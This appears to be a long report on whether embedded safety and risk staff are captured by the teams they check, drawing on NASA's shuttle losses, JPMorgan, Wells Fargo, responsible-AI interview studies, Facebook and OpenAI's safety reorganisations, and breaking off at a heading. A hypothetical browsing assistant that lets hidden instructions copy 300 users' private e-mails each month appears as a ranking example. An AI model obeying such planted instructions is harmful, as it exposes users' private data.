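The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed its work.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) titled its chapter on safety staff "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference between Marshall and Thiokol on the evening before the launch, and the team that made the key decisions during the countdown didn't include one.

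NASA's safety, reliability and quality staff worked at the centres that built and prepared the shuttle. At Marshall, their director reported to the head of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware. At Kennedy, the launch site, most of them reported to the supervisors responsible for getting the shuttle ready. The chief engineer at headquarters had overall responsibility for safety, but only two of the office's 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

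The clearest failure of NASA's safety staff was missing a pattern in the O-ring damage. NASA found one problem with the O-rings in the main booster joints during the first nine flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half of the flights had one. If the underlying rate had never changed, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The commissioners chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results, which makes the split look more striking than it was. But the increase also had a likely cause. NASA had doubled the pressure of its joint leak tests, and the higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach the O-rings. Wiley Bunn, director of reliability and quality assurance at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said his staff had the figures, and that if someone had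 assembled them properly "the data just jumps off the page at you".

Nobody had assembled them, so this looks like weakness rather than capture. The reporting line may still have contributed, because an unfilled safety post spares a hardware manager arguments with a safety engineer, and Marshall had been losing safety staff while the number of flights rose.

One decision looks more like changed judgement. In 1983 the safety director at Johnson, the centre that managed the shuttle programme, proposed that the other centres stop reporting most of their problems to the programme's managers. He later explained that the old rules weren't productive for the shuttle's "operational" phase, which NASA had declared in 1982 after four test flights. He may just have wanted less paperwork, but he also seems to have accepted the programme's description of the shuttle as a proven vehicle, which a safety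 director had more reason than most to doubt.

### Engineers who came to expect damage

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how the booster engineers at Marshall and Thiokol handled the O-rings. The design allowed for no O-ring damage, but gas eroded one on the second shuttle flight. The engineers investigated, found an explanation, calculated that the seal had a margin of safety, and recorded the erosion as an acceptable risk. They then treated damage within that margin as normal, and when worse damage appeared, they investigated and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find managers breaking rules, but concluded that they had mostly followed them.

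The Rogers Commission took a harsher view, concluding in its history of the joint that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk, while NASA played it down in management briefings. The two accounts differ mainly on whether people believed what they reported.

Before a shuttle flight in April 1985, engineers expected at most 0.070 inches of erosion on the main O-ring of the nozzle joint, a different joint from the one that failed on Challenger. After the flight, they found 0.171 inches, along with 0.032 inches on the backup ring, eight times the expected maximum there. Marshall placed a launch constraint, a formal notice that the problem was serious enough to justify not launching, on the next six flights, then waived it each time without telling senior managers. This could be seen as concealment, but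 Vaughan argued that outsiders misread such waivers, which were a routine and documented procedure at NASA.

Both accounts are probably right about some of the people. Many engineers seem to have sincerely accepted the erosion, but Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers in a memo that summer that the joint could kill a crew. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather, but its managers overruled them after a private discussion. The Rogers Commission described the decision as involving a conflict between engineering data and management judgements.

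Vaughan's study is the best evidence in these inquiries that ordinary technical work can change people's judgement. However, the engineers she studied belonged to the host team that built and managed the boosters, and nobody had appointed them to check the boosters independently. Her study therefore shows what trusted colleagues would have told a safety engineer who joined such a team, with calculations to support it, but not whether the engineer would have come to agree.

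### Safety that a programme could buy

The Rogers Commission wanted a safety office with direct authority across NASA, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created a headquarters office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority, and the programmes still provided most of the funding for safety staff at the centres. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most NASA safety managers believed central funding would make them independent. It recommended this change, but NASA did not adopt it.

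Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a programme's budget still determined how much safety work the programme could "buy" from a centre's safety organisation. In Nadia's company, Paul's team would pay for her time by the quarter and could buy less of it when money was short.

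One official held four roles across Johnson Space Center, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. He ran the safety review before each launch for headquarters and also advised the programme on safety, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam while Columbia was in orbit, but were "largely silent". The board attributed this to their lack of resources and analytical ability independent of the programme, which left them to either approve its analyses or argue with people who almost always had more information. On that account, their silence is another case of weakness, although staff who were afraid to speak, or who thought the foam was harmless, would also have been silent.

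Engineers at two NASA centres exchanged anxious e-mails about the damage but did not send them to the managers running the mission. Colleagues assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused. The first group briefly withheld its judgement and the second was overruled, but both were engineers rather than safety staff.

Over 22 years of foam strikes, shuttle managers came to accept them as normal and see them as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a piece of foam hit one of the boosters. The review before the next flight restated earlier assessments and nobody challenged them, although the headquarters safety office screened this process and signed the certificate that the shuttle was ready. During Columbia's flight, the manager chairing the mission team looked up the argument for flying after the October strike and called it "lousy" in an e-mail. Anyone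 at the earlier review could have noticed how weak it was, but by then they were used to reading that foam was acceptable.

The board also warned that, because quality staff at Kennedy sat inside the division that prepared the shuttle, they risked becoming too "familiar" with the work they checked. It did not report that anyone's judgement had slipped for this reason.

NASA accepted the findings of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, as CBS News' *NASA Vows To Fix Flaws* reported. The board wanted an independent engineering authority with the sole power to waive technical requirements, funding from headquarters, and no responsibility for schedule or cost. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. NASA later gave engineering and safety officials outside its programmes a formal say in technical decisions, with separate funding.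 The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was already about two in three.

### Risk managers beside JPMorgan's traders

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. By early 2012 its London traders, one of whom other traders nicknamed the London Whale, held very large positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. On 10 May the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of April. According to the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, the bank stated in its quarterly report that its controls over what it told investors had been effective. By July the loss had reached $5.8 billion.

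The office had its own risk managers, finance staff and a valuation control group, which checked the prices that traders put on their positions. In 2013 the SEC found that this group was ineffective, so the bank had not fully detected its first-quarter losses. The office's finance chief had only a secondary reporting line to the bank's chief financial officer. An internal task force found that the finance team took too narrow a view of its job, in part because it thought the risk managers should raise any problems with the portfolio. The committee that should have supervised the office's risks did not regularly include anyone from outside the office.

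Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, said that the risk team "did not challenge the front office enough" or pass on its concerns, according to International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings*. He also said that the office had breached its risk limits twice in the first quarter. In a March 2013 report, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of limits and warning levels from January to April. The two counts probably cover different kinds of limit. The number of breaches in the Senate's count suggests that traders and risk managers had stopped acting on many of the limits.

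The office also changed how it measured risk. In January its positions helped push the whole bank over its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much the bank could lose on a bad day. At the end of that month the office switched to a new model, which its own staff had developed and the bank's central reviewers had approved. The new model roughly halved the office's figure and ended the breach while the traders kept adding to their positions, a pattern that fits goal displacement.

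In early 2012 another measure put the portfolio's possible loss over a year at about $6.3 billion, and the office's chief market risk officer wrote in an e-mail that the numbers looked like "garbage". The final loss was about $6.2 billion. The close match is largely a coincidence, because the measure estimated an extreme loss, one that should happen about once in a thousand years, rather than forecasting the actual one. The officer had seen the figure double or triple in a short time, which can be a sign of a faulty calculation. His e-mail suggests that he sincerely disbelieved the number, but it doesn't show whether sitting beside the traders made him readier to do so. An independent check that week would have been more useful than his opinion.

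There is better evidence of withheld judgement. A committee of the bank's board found that the office's risk managers didn't feel independent enough of its business and didn't think they had the power to ask hard questions or take their concerns to the central risk organisation. Economic models of career concerns would predict this. But the risk managers gave this account after the loss, and having missed a $6 billion problem, they had reason to say they had felt unable to speak. A shortage of risk managers and some managers' lack of the necessary skills also played a part. The bank's chief risk officer had started only in January, and the task force accepted that he hadn't had time to make sure the office's risk team worked properly.

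The bank's account relied heavily on the traders' recollections, not all of which the task force could verify. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the report an inside job and pointed out that its assessment of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched the conclusions he had already reached about himself. The Senate investigators did not share the bank's incentive to be lenient, but their committee was pressing for tighter regulation, which gave it reason to be harsh.

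Most of the senior people involved left the office, and JPMorgan Chase promised to overhaul its management. In January 2013 the bank agreed to orders from two federal regulators, and it told investors that it had made or was making a number of the required changes. These statements don't show whether it became any easier for a risk manager to object to a large position.

### The risk officer who answered to Wells Fargo's retail bank

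Wells Fargo's branch employees had to meet demanding sales targets, and some met them by opening accounts without customers' permission. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle the matter, and the public learned that it had dismissed about 5,300 people for such practices over roughly five years. The board's independent directors published the findings of their own investigation in April 2017.

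Wells Fargo's retail bank had its own group risk officer, who reported directly to the retail bank's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and secondarily to the company's chief risk officer. Tolstedt was responsible for both the sales targets and the career of the person whose job was to warn about them. The directors found that the company's central functions had little authority over its businesses and tended to defer to them.

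The directors concluded that Tolstedt and her risk officer had failed to report problems upward and had worked to prevent others from doing so. They kept information from the board, including the number of people dismissed. This is the clearest case of withheld information in any of these inquiries. The risk officer's private view is less clear. She may have known that the targets were causing the fraud, or she may have thought that the dismissals proved the controls were working and that the board would overreact to the number.

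The bank dismissed about 1% of the retail bank's staff for misconduct each year, and the chief executive took this as a sign that nearly everyone behaved well. But the bank could dismiss only the people it caught, and a rate that stayed the same every year suggests a steady cause. Lawyers, auditors and personnel managers each dealt with the part of the problem that reached them. The auditors, for instance, concluded that the process for catching offenders worked, which was a reasonable answer to a narrow question. None of these people sat inside the retail bank. They failed mostly because their functions were weak and responsibility was divided, and moving the risk officer into a central function would not have fixed that by itself.

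The directors also stood to benefit from an account in which executives misled them, because they had been on the board while the practices continued. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. Still, the record shows how many people were dismissed and that the board did not receive that number.

Afterwards the bank ended its sales targets for branch staff, dismissed the risk officer, and moved control staff out of its businesses into central functions. Because it changed the targets and the reporting lines at nearly the same time, any later improvement can't show which change mattered more.

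### The disadvantage of starting from a disaster

Investigators in these cases kept finding checkers who depended on the people they checked, which would be unsurprising even if the dependence did no harm. Suppose 1,000 teams have safety staff, 800 of the teams control those staff's pay, and 1% of teams suffer a disaster whoever controls the pay. There would be ten disasters, and inquiries would find dependent safety staff in eight of them. Someone who read only those ten inquiries might wrongly blame the arrangement, because they would not see that it was just as common among the other 990 teams.

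NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money during the 87 safe flights between Challenger and Columbia, as well as during the two that ended in disaster. This dependence may have made an accident more likely, but two accidents are too few to show by how much.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied organisations with good safety records. One was Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion and had recorded more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Another was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The failure rate was 2.9% for launches it checked and 14.6% for commercial launches. The board concluded that technical and safety engineers should control technical requirements and have an equal voice with programme managers.

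This comparison has the opposite problem, because the board chose the organisations for their success and did not look for independent safety functions that had failed. Air Force and commercial rockets also differ in more than who checks them, probably including how much their customers will pay to avoid a failure. Naval Reactors is an odd model for separation. Its technical authority is independent of the programme managers, but is itself responsible for safety instead of leaving it to a separate oversight office. Naval Reactors also regularly rotates key headquarters staff through field posts, which keeps them close to the work.

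Hindsight causes a different error, because it makes an accepted risk look like one that someone should obviously have refused. By 2003 the shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. To an engineer in 2002, foam damage was one of more than 3,000 accepted risks. After it led to the loss of Columbia in February 2003, everyone knew to look at it. But NASA had not reviewed more than 36% of the waivers, or over 1,100, for ten years, which was poor practice whether or not any of those parts ever failed.

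The Rogers Commission allowed for hindsight only when judging NASA's outside safety advisory panel. It wrote that nobody could charge the panel with failure over accidents "that in hindsight were clearly probable", but it didn't make the same allowance for Marshall's safety staff. The difference is partly fair, because looking for trends in failures was a standard part of the staff's work. But how much they should be blamed also depends on how many other trends in the shuttle's records would have looked as alarming as the O-ring trend if they had ended in an accident.

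The inquiries are also less independent of each other than they seem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that Challenger and Columbia were both lost partly because NASA's organisational system failed. Vaughan had advised the board, and a history volume published by NASA (2006) credits its emphasis on the organisation partly to her urging. The board's account of foam therefore does not independently confirm her account of O-rings. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, also notes that journalists and academics relied on the Rogers Commission's evidence and mostly added analysis that confirmed its explanation.

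The most persuasive evidence comes from people who criticised the shuttle's safety organisation before the loss of Columbia in 2003. The General Accounting Office did so in 1990. In 1999, after several close calls, an assessment team found the safety organisation insufficiently independent and the programme too ready to treat past success as a reason to accept more risk. In March 2001 NASA's inspector general criticised the overlapping safety jobs at Johnson Space Center. A task force wrote in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. However, the outside advisory panel had concluded in 1996 that the programme's new contracting arrangements created no unacceptable risks.

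AI companies could collect this kind of evidence now by having an outside engineer review fifty closed safety objections, chosen at random regardless of what happened after launch. Some would concern products that never caused harm, so no inquiry would examine how those objections were handled.

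## Interviews with ethics and integrity staff in technology companies

Many researchers have asked staff at ordinary technology companies what happens when they raise a concern. These staff build AI systems or work on what the industry calls responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Wesley Hanwen Deng and colleagues, reviews 161 such studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies are therefore good evidence of how staff describe their work, but weak evidence of what causes it.

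More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than building and releasing products. Staff often had to work within timelines and budgets set by product teams or model developers, and some had time only for a superficial check for bias. Leaders often pushed back when a safeguard would cost money or delay a launch. Some interviewees said that colleagues avoided the work for these reasons, so those who stay may be unusually committed or unusually willing to accept having little power.

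The figure of 120 counts papers, not people or companies, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is. Deng and colleagues are also insiders, since all nine have published studies of this kind and five work at Microsoft Research. Few of the studies focus on generative AI, and the reviewers recommend studying OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind next.

### What the performance review counts

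*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Eleven of the 26 did responsible-AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. Interviewees said that performance reviews did not count this work, and one reported that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their evaluations. A volunteer's rating presumably came from the manager of their ordinary job, who had little reason to value hours spent elsewhere. Nadia would be in that position if she had a solid line to Paul and no line to Ruth.

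The interviewers asked what the company's pay and reviews were meant to encourage and what they actually encouraged. Most often, people said their companies measured them on work that brought in revenue. Some volunteers risked their careers to investigate possible bias in models that were about to launch, and several companies set up a full-time team only after seeing what their volunteers had found.

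These findings describe an earlier period. Deng and colleagues report that studies since 2023 describe more dedicated jobs and more routine procedures. In some companies, good documentation of model evaluations now counts towards a person's performance targets. Paul could show a finished document at his calibration meeting, but he can't show a harm that never happened. Staff in other studies, however, feared that documentation was turning into box-ticking, a form of goal displacement.

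Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies (*Minimum Viable Ethics*, 2024). Some of the companies had release reviews with several checkpoints by then, but formal procedures did not necessarily give ethics staff authority. One applied scientist, at a company with well-defined guidelines, had three months to work on a major product before its launch and received the message "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think". Staff also worried about how managers would judge projects that helped only a small group of users. Several participants lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews.

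*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, 2023) found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies that organised work around product launches and rewarded it based on metrics. Frequent reorganisations made this worse, because staff lost the relationships and knowledge they relied on. Raising an ethical problem therefore carried considerable personal risk.

In all of these accounts, companies reward what they can count, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model assumes. The accounts include much less about who writes the reviews. Neither Rakova and colleagues nor Ahlawat and colleagues compared staff rated by a product manager with staff rated by a central function, so their interviews can't show how much Nadia would gain if Ruth took over her rating, especially if Ruth's own managers also counted launches.

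### Making the case in the product team's terms

Ethics staff who lack authority have to rely on persuasion. Ali and colleagues found that these staff spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources, presenting ethical changes as improvements in product quality, and asking to join projects earlier. In the 2019 interviews, the closest match to embedded safety staff were people who sat inside product teams. They said they often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which users leave).

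Ranking problems by churn can change which ones look important. Suppose Nadia's browsing assistant has two flaws. One makes it misread prices on shopping sites, which affects two million people a month and drives away 1% of them, or 20,000. The other lets hidden instructions copy the private e-mails of 300 people a month. A team that ranked problems by churn would fix the price flaw first, because the e-mail flaw could drive away at most 300 of the people it affects each month.

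Ahlawat and colleagues heard of similar cases. One engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life, but the product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not affect its main goals. A product manager who worked on fairness said a change that significantly hurt product results had almost no chance unless it also reduced a legal risk in the near future.

Arguing in the product team's terms isn't capture in itself. Nadia can talk to Paul about lost users while knowing that the leaked e-mails matter more. Some of Ahlawat's participants did this deliberately, building a business case to avoid an argument about values. Ethics staff also narrowed their requests in advance to what they thought product teams would accept. If Nadia never mentions the leak because she expects Paul to refuse, she is withholding her judgement, and Paul won't know that she disagrees.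 Other participants sincerely equated ethical AI with accuracy or with a consistent experience for every user. Some of them may have picked up this view from product teams, but others may have held it before they took the job.

Regulation gave staff an argument that didn't depend on product metrics. One participant said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, that would override any amount of executive disagreement. But relying on the legal argument also narrowed the work. Another participant, who had worked on transparency until the team shifted to compliance, felt that the team now served the business rather than the people who used its products. Deng and colleagues found a similar worry about appeals to profit, and researchers have warned in several studies that such appeals can turn responsible AI into a branding exercise.

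Ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because fixes, unlike measurements, may delay a launch or remove a feature. One participant's team had added a fairness metric to the company's testing platform but found it harder to get people to act on it. A company could therefore publish a growing list of safety measurements without making its products much safer.

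### The product manager's side

Ethics staff and engineers tend to describe product managers as the people who decide. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. Most interviewees saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders, not as "gatekeepers" who make ethical decisions on their own authority.

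They confirmed what ethics staff said about rewards. One interviewee said that promotions were closely tied to shipping products, and that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to move forward would be a disaster for the company. For Paul, an objection with no suggested fix threatens his promotion and doesn't tell him how to resolve it. Nadia may get further by proposing a filter along with her test result.

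Some product managers, usually in larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with responsible AI. One said he trusted that colleagues had approved a tool before it reached him. This would make an embedded engineer's silence more dangerous than an outsider's, because the product manager could take it as approval. If the engineer drops a concern because she thinks the decision is the product manager's, and he goes ahead because he thinks safety is her job, nobody has decided to accept the risk.

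Product managers and ethics staff both have reason to place responsibility elsewhere. A product manager who calls herself a guardrail can leave hard ethical questions to her superiors, while an ethics specialist who calls product managers gatekeepers has an explanation for having achieved little. Their agreement about promotion is more convincing, because product managers benefit from the existing system and have less reason than ethics staff to complain about it.

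The survey is weaker evidence. About 77% of respondents named unclear definitions of responsibility as a challenge, and 37% named a lack of incentives. But 27% ticked "none" in the same list, so at least 4% must have ticked both "none" and a challenge. Only about half of the 303 respondents chose "product manager" as the best description of their role, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing.

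Smith and colleagues also found that the odds of using each of eight responsible-AI practices were about 1.9 to 4.4 times higher where respondents reported that leaders were committed to responsible AI. Clear incentives went with higher odds of six practices, including audits and tests for bias, but not of protecting private data or documenting how a system works, which one person can do with little effort. The same people reported both the conditions and the practices, so an optimistic respondent could have exaggerated both. If the link is real, a company that wants its safety engineers heard may need to change the product manager's performance review as well as the engineer's, because managers would have a reason to want the engineer's test results if their own promotions depended partly on them.

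### How people describe changes in their own views

Of these interview studies, Ahlawat's comes closest to showing changed judgement. Many participants thought their main contribution was to provide accurate analysis, and that they lacked the background to settle trade-offs. Some were only recognising that they had no power over the product, but several seemed to think this was how things should be. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still believed that product managers should decide, since a model also has to be useful and affordable.

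That is an opinion about who should decide, not about the size of the risk. An engineer can believe that Paul should have the last word and still give him an unsoftened estimate of the risk. Another participant came closer to a judgement about risk, agreeing with the company's decision to market a new technology as very experimental because there was "room for it to mess up". But many careful people would also accept a clearly labelled experiment. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed people only once, so the interviews don't show what these participants would have said before they worked with product teams.

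According to Deng and colleagues, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. At the second interview, they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. In several other studies, people said they had become more aware of fairness and transparency since they began working on AI. These findings are self-reported, and most people would be happy to report such changes.

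Nobody quoted by Rakova, Ahlawat or Smith and their colleagues says that they have become more lenient. They may not have, but someone whose standards had slipped would probably describe the change as experience. If Nadia now thinks 5.5% is acceptable, she might tell an interviewer that she used to worry about the wrong things, and she might be right. The interview script that Rakova and colleagues published includes questions about how a person's role had changed and how they would rate their company's tolerance for risk from one to five, but it has no question about whether the person's own tolerance had changed.

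### What interviews can miss

People can usually report that a manager pressed them, because they remember the conversation, but they are worse at noticing a slow change in their own beliefs. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments, for example, greatly underestimated their own bias. Interviews that revealed no changes in judgement would therefore be weak evidence that such changes are rare.

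Interviews can also overstate the pressure on staff if those who feel it are more likely to take part. Suppose 200 people do this work and 40 of them feel under pressure. If 30% of those 40 accept an invitation, but only 5% of the other 160 do, the interviewer meets 12 people who feel pressure and eight who don't. Pressure would appear to affect 60% of staff, when the true figure is 20%. More studies wouldn't correct this if they all recruited in the same way.

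Rakova, Ahlawat and Smith, each working with colleagues, asked some participants to recommend others, who may well have had similar complaints. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may have brought in people who already cared about responsible AI. People who resign and criticise their employer in public, as some have done at AI laboratories, are probably even less typical.

The way interviewers find people can also leave out captured staff. Ahlawat and colleagues searched LinkedIn for profiles with headings such as "AI ethics" and "responsible AI". This was a reasonable way to find ethics specialists, but it would tend to miss those who had stopped thinking of themselves as specialists, such as an engineer who had come to think of herself as part of the browsing team and now called herself a software engineer.

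Fear can make participants guarded. Only 11 of the 26 interviews in the 2019 study were recorded, and several people asked to check the notes to protect their anonymity. Google paid for the product manager study, and a large technology company sent the invitation to its employees and partners, assuring them that it would not see the data. This does not mean that anyone influenced the answers, but a product manager who doubted the assurance might have been careful about what they said.

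Comparing staff with outsiders gives only weak evidence of capture. One survey in the review by Deng and colleagues found that the American public cared more than AI practitioners about transparency, accountability and privacy. The work could have caused that gap, or people who cared less about these issues could have been more likely to choose it. Only questioning the same people before and after they joined a product team could separate these explanations.

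These weaknesses affect claims about frequency and changed judgement more than the basic finding that staff face pressure. Some accounts are specific enough to be useful regardless of who gave them. Several of Ahlawat's participants, at different companies, said that problems that dominated the news after a generative AI product launched were already known inside the company. Product teams and ethics staff had disagreed about some of these problems, and at least some of the staff were overruled. Other problems had become part of a discussion about how much risk was acceptable.

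### Facebook's civic integrity team

Documents written at the time don't depend on anyone's memory, and an unusually large number of Facebook's became public. Its civic integrity team worked on harms related to elections and public debate. Time magazine reported in October 2021 that the team had about 200 members, who subscribed to an informal oath to put the public's interest before Facebook's. The oath gave them an identity separate from the company's products. Ashforth and Mael's theory suggests this should make it easier to disagree with a product team.

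In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up its civic integrity team and moved the members into other parts of its integrity organisation. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the team, later told 60 Minutes that this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest what was needed to keep Facebook from being dangerous. She copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them that September, and her lawyers gave them to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

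Facebook disputed her account of the break-up. Guy Rosen, its vice-president for integrity, said that the company had merged the team into a larger central integrity team rather than disbanding it, so that its work on elections could also be applied to subjects such as health. That reason is plausible, and a larger central team could have had more influence than a small specialised one. On his account, the break-up also wasn't simply a matter of moving safety staff under product managers.

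The documents show more clearly what happened when an ethical aim became a product metric. In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it measured largely through comments, reactions and shares. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for people's well-being. Facebook's researchers later warned that the change was rewarding outrage. In April 2020, according to the Journal, staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the system predicted people would share in long chains. An internal note recorded that Zuckerberg was unwilling to apply the proposal widely if it would materially reduce the interactions metric.

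The metric that stood for users' well-being had become a reason to reject a change meant to protect them. Zuckerberg denied the broader accusation in October 2021, arguing that promoting angry content made no sense for a company that relies on advertising, because advertisers don't want to appear beside such content. But his argument is about the company's motives, and a metric can favor angry posts even if nobody intends it to.

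The staff who wrote these warnings had kept their judgement, and their leaders overruled them. The documents are poor evidence of how many other staff had come to accept the metric, because people who thought the ranking was fine had no reason to write a memo against it, and Haugen had little reason to copy a memo that praised it.

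## AI laboratories: where safety staff were moved and to whom they report

Facebook and its critics disagreed about whether it had broken up its civic integrity team or merged it into a stronger central one. OpenAI and its critics have had much the same disagreement about its safety teams several times.

### Six changes in 26 months

In December 2023 OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division, whose head had left in July, with three teams. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Superalignment on keeping AI systems that are smarter than people in line with human aims, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of the company's underlying models. Of the three teams, only Safety Systems is agreed by all to have survived.

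OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both the team's leaders left, and moved its researchers into the wider research organisation. Another team, AGI Readiness, ended that October when its leader resigned, according to The Next Web. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people.) By April 2025 OpenAI had also changed how it handled decisions about severe risks. A spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* said the company had put "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders. By then, the head of preparedness had moved to a team working on health care.

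In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven members to other teams, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Platformer writes that the team promoted the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, while TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* describes it as the unit that worked on alignment, the research that tries to make AI act as people intend. Platformer's description fits later events better, because OpenAI still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, that July. The seven may never have checked a model before its release, so their transfer is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety checks.

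A larger change came in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by Wired's Maxwell Zeff that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Neither side disputes that separate leaders now handle separate subjects, but they disagree about whether those leaders still form a team.

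Where those leaders work each day matters more for capture than what the company calls them. The Next Web's original article placed them inside the teams shipping the product, which would make them embedded safety staff. OpenAI's answer places them in a central safety function. Both descriptions could be accurate if a leader works beside the people training a model but reports directly to Jain. If OpenAI's answer is accurate, it is clear whom these leaders report to, but not which team's deadlines they hear about each day.

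OpenAI's head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, also changed jobs. OpenAI had hired him from Anthropic in February, and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that he still held the post. By August he was working on the implications of self-improving AI.

The changes seem to have continued after July. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

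OpenAI made six such changes in 26 months, counting from the end of Superalignment. Reorganising this often could make capture less likely, because the hidden favours Tirole describes depend on long relationships, and a safety engineer who changes managers every few months has little time to form them. But it also breaks up relationships that would help her resist a product team, as with the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues studied. When a central safety team at OpenAI has just changed its name, head and purpose, a safety engineer's most stable colleagues may be the people building the model.

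### The case for one leader over research and safety

Chen wrote in his memo that the reason for the merger was speed: OpenAI was training models more often and had greatly shortened its release cycles, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

When release cycles are shorter, fixing a fault found in a late safety check takes up more of the cycle. Suppose safety staff find a fault in the final review, and removing it takes 30 days of further training. That is a sixth of the cycle at a company that releases a model every 180 days. At a company that releases one every 60 days, it is half the cycle, and the repair probably disrupts work on the next model too. If the staff had found the fault early in training, researchers might have removed it in five days by changing the training data.

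A safety manager outside research can only ask for that change, and the researchers may have other priorities, but a vice-president in charge of both research and safety can order it. She can also move people or computing power between the two groups without negotiating with another executive. If a model turns out to be dangerous, she can't blame the researchers for ignoring the safety staff, or the safety staff for warning too late, because she manages both.

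Some people outside OpenAI have defended this kind of merger. When the company moved its Superalignment researchers into the research organisation in 2024, Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought separating the team might have been the mistake all along, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. The experts were speaking two years before the July 2026 merger, about a team that did long-term research rather than launch reviews. That concern still applies, since a researcher who sees safety staff as opponents has less reason to show them an embarrassing result.

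The Next Web offers a similar defence of splitting the preparedness work. It says that in a central team, the people writing the assessments are not those closest to the models, and that many security organisations have put their specialists beside the engineers for that reason. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that technological advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply.

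The cases of the Norwegian data scientists and Boeing's human factors specialists are evidence that working close to a team helps with speed and information, but not that it preserves independence. In their reforms after fatal accidents, Boeing and NASA both moved the people who approve the work further away from the people who do it.

### The case against

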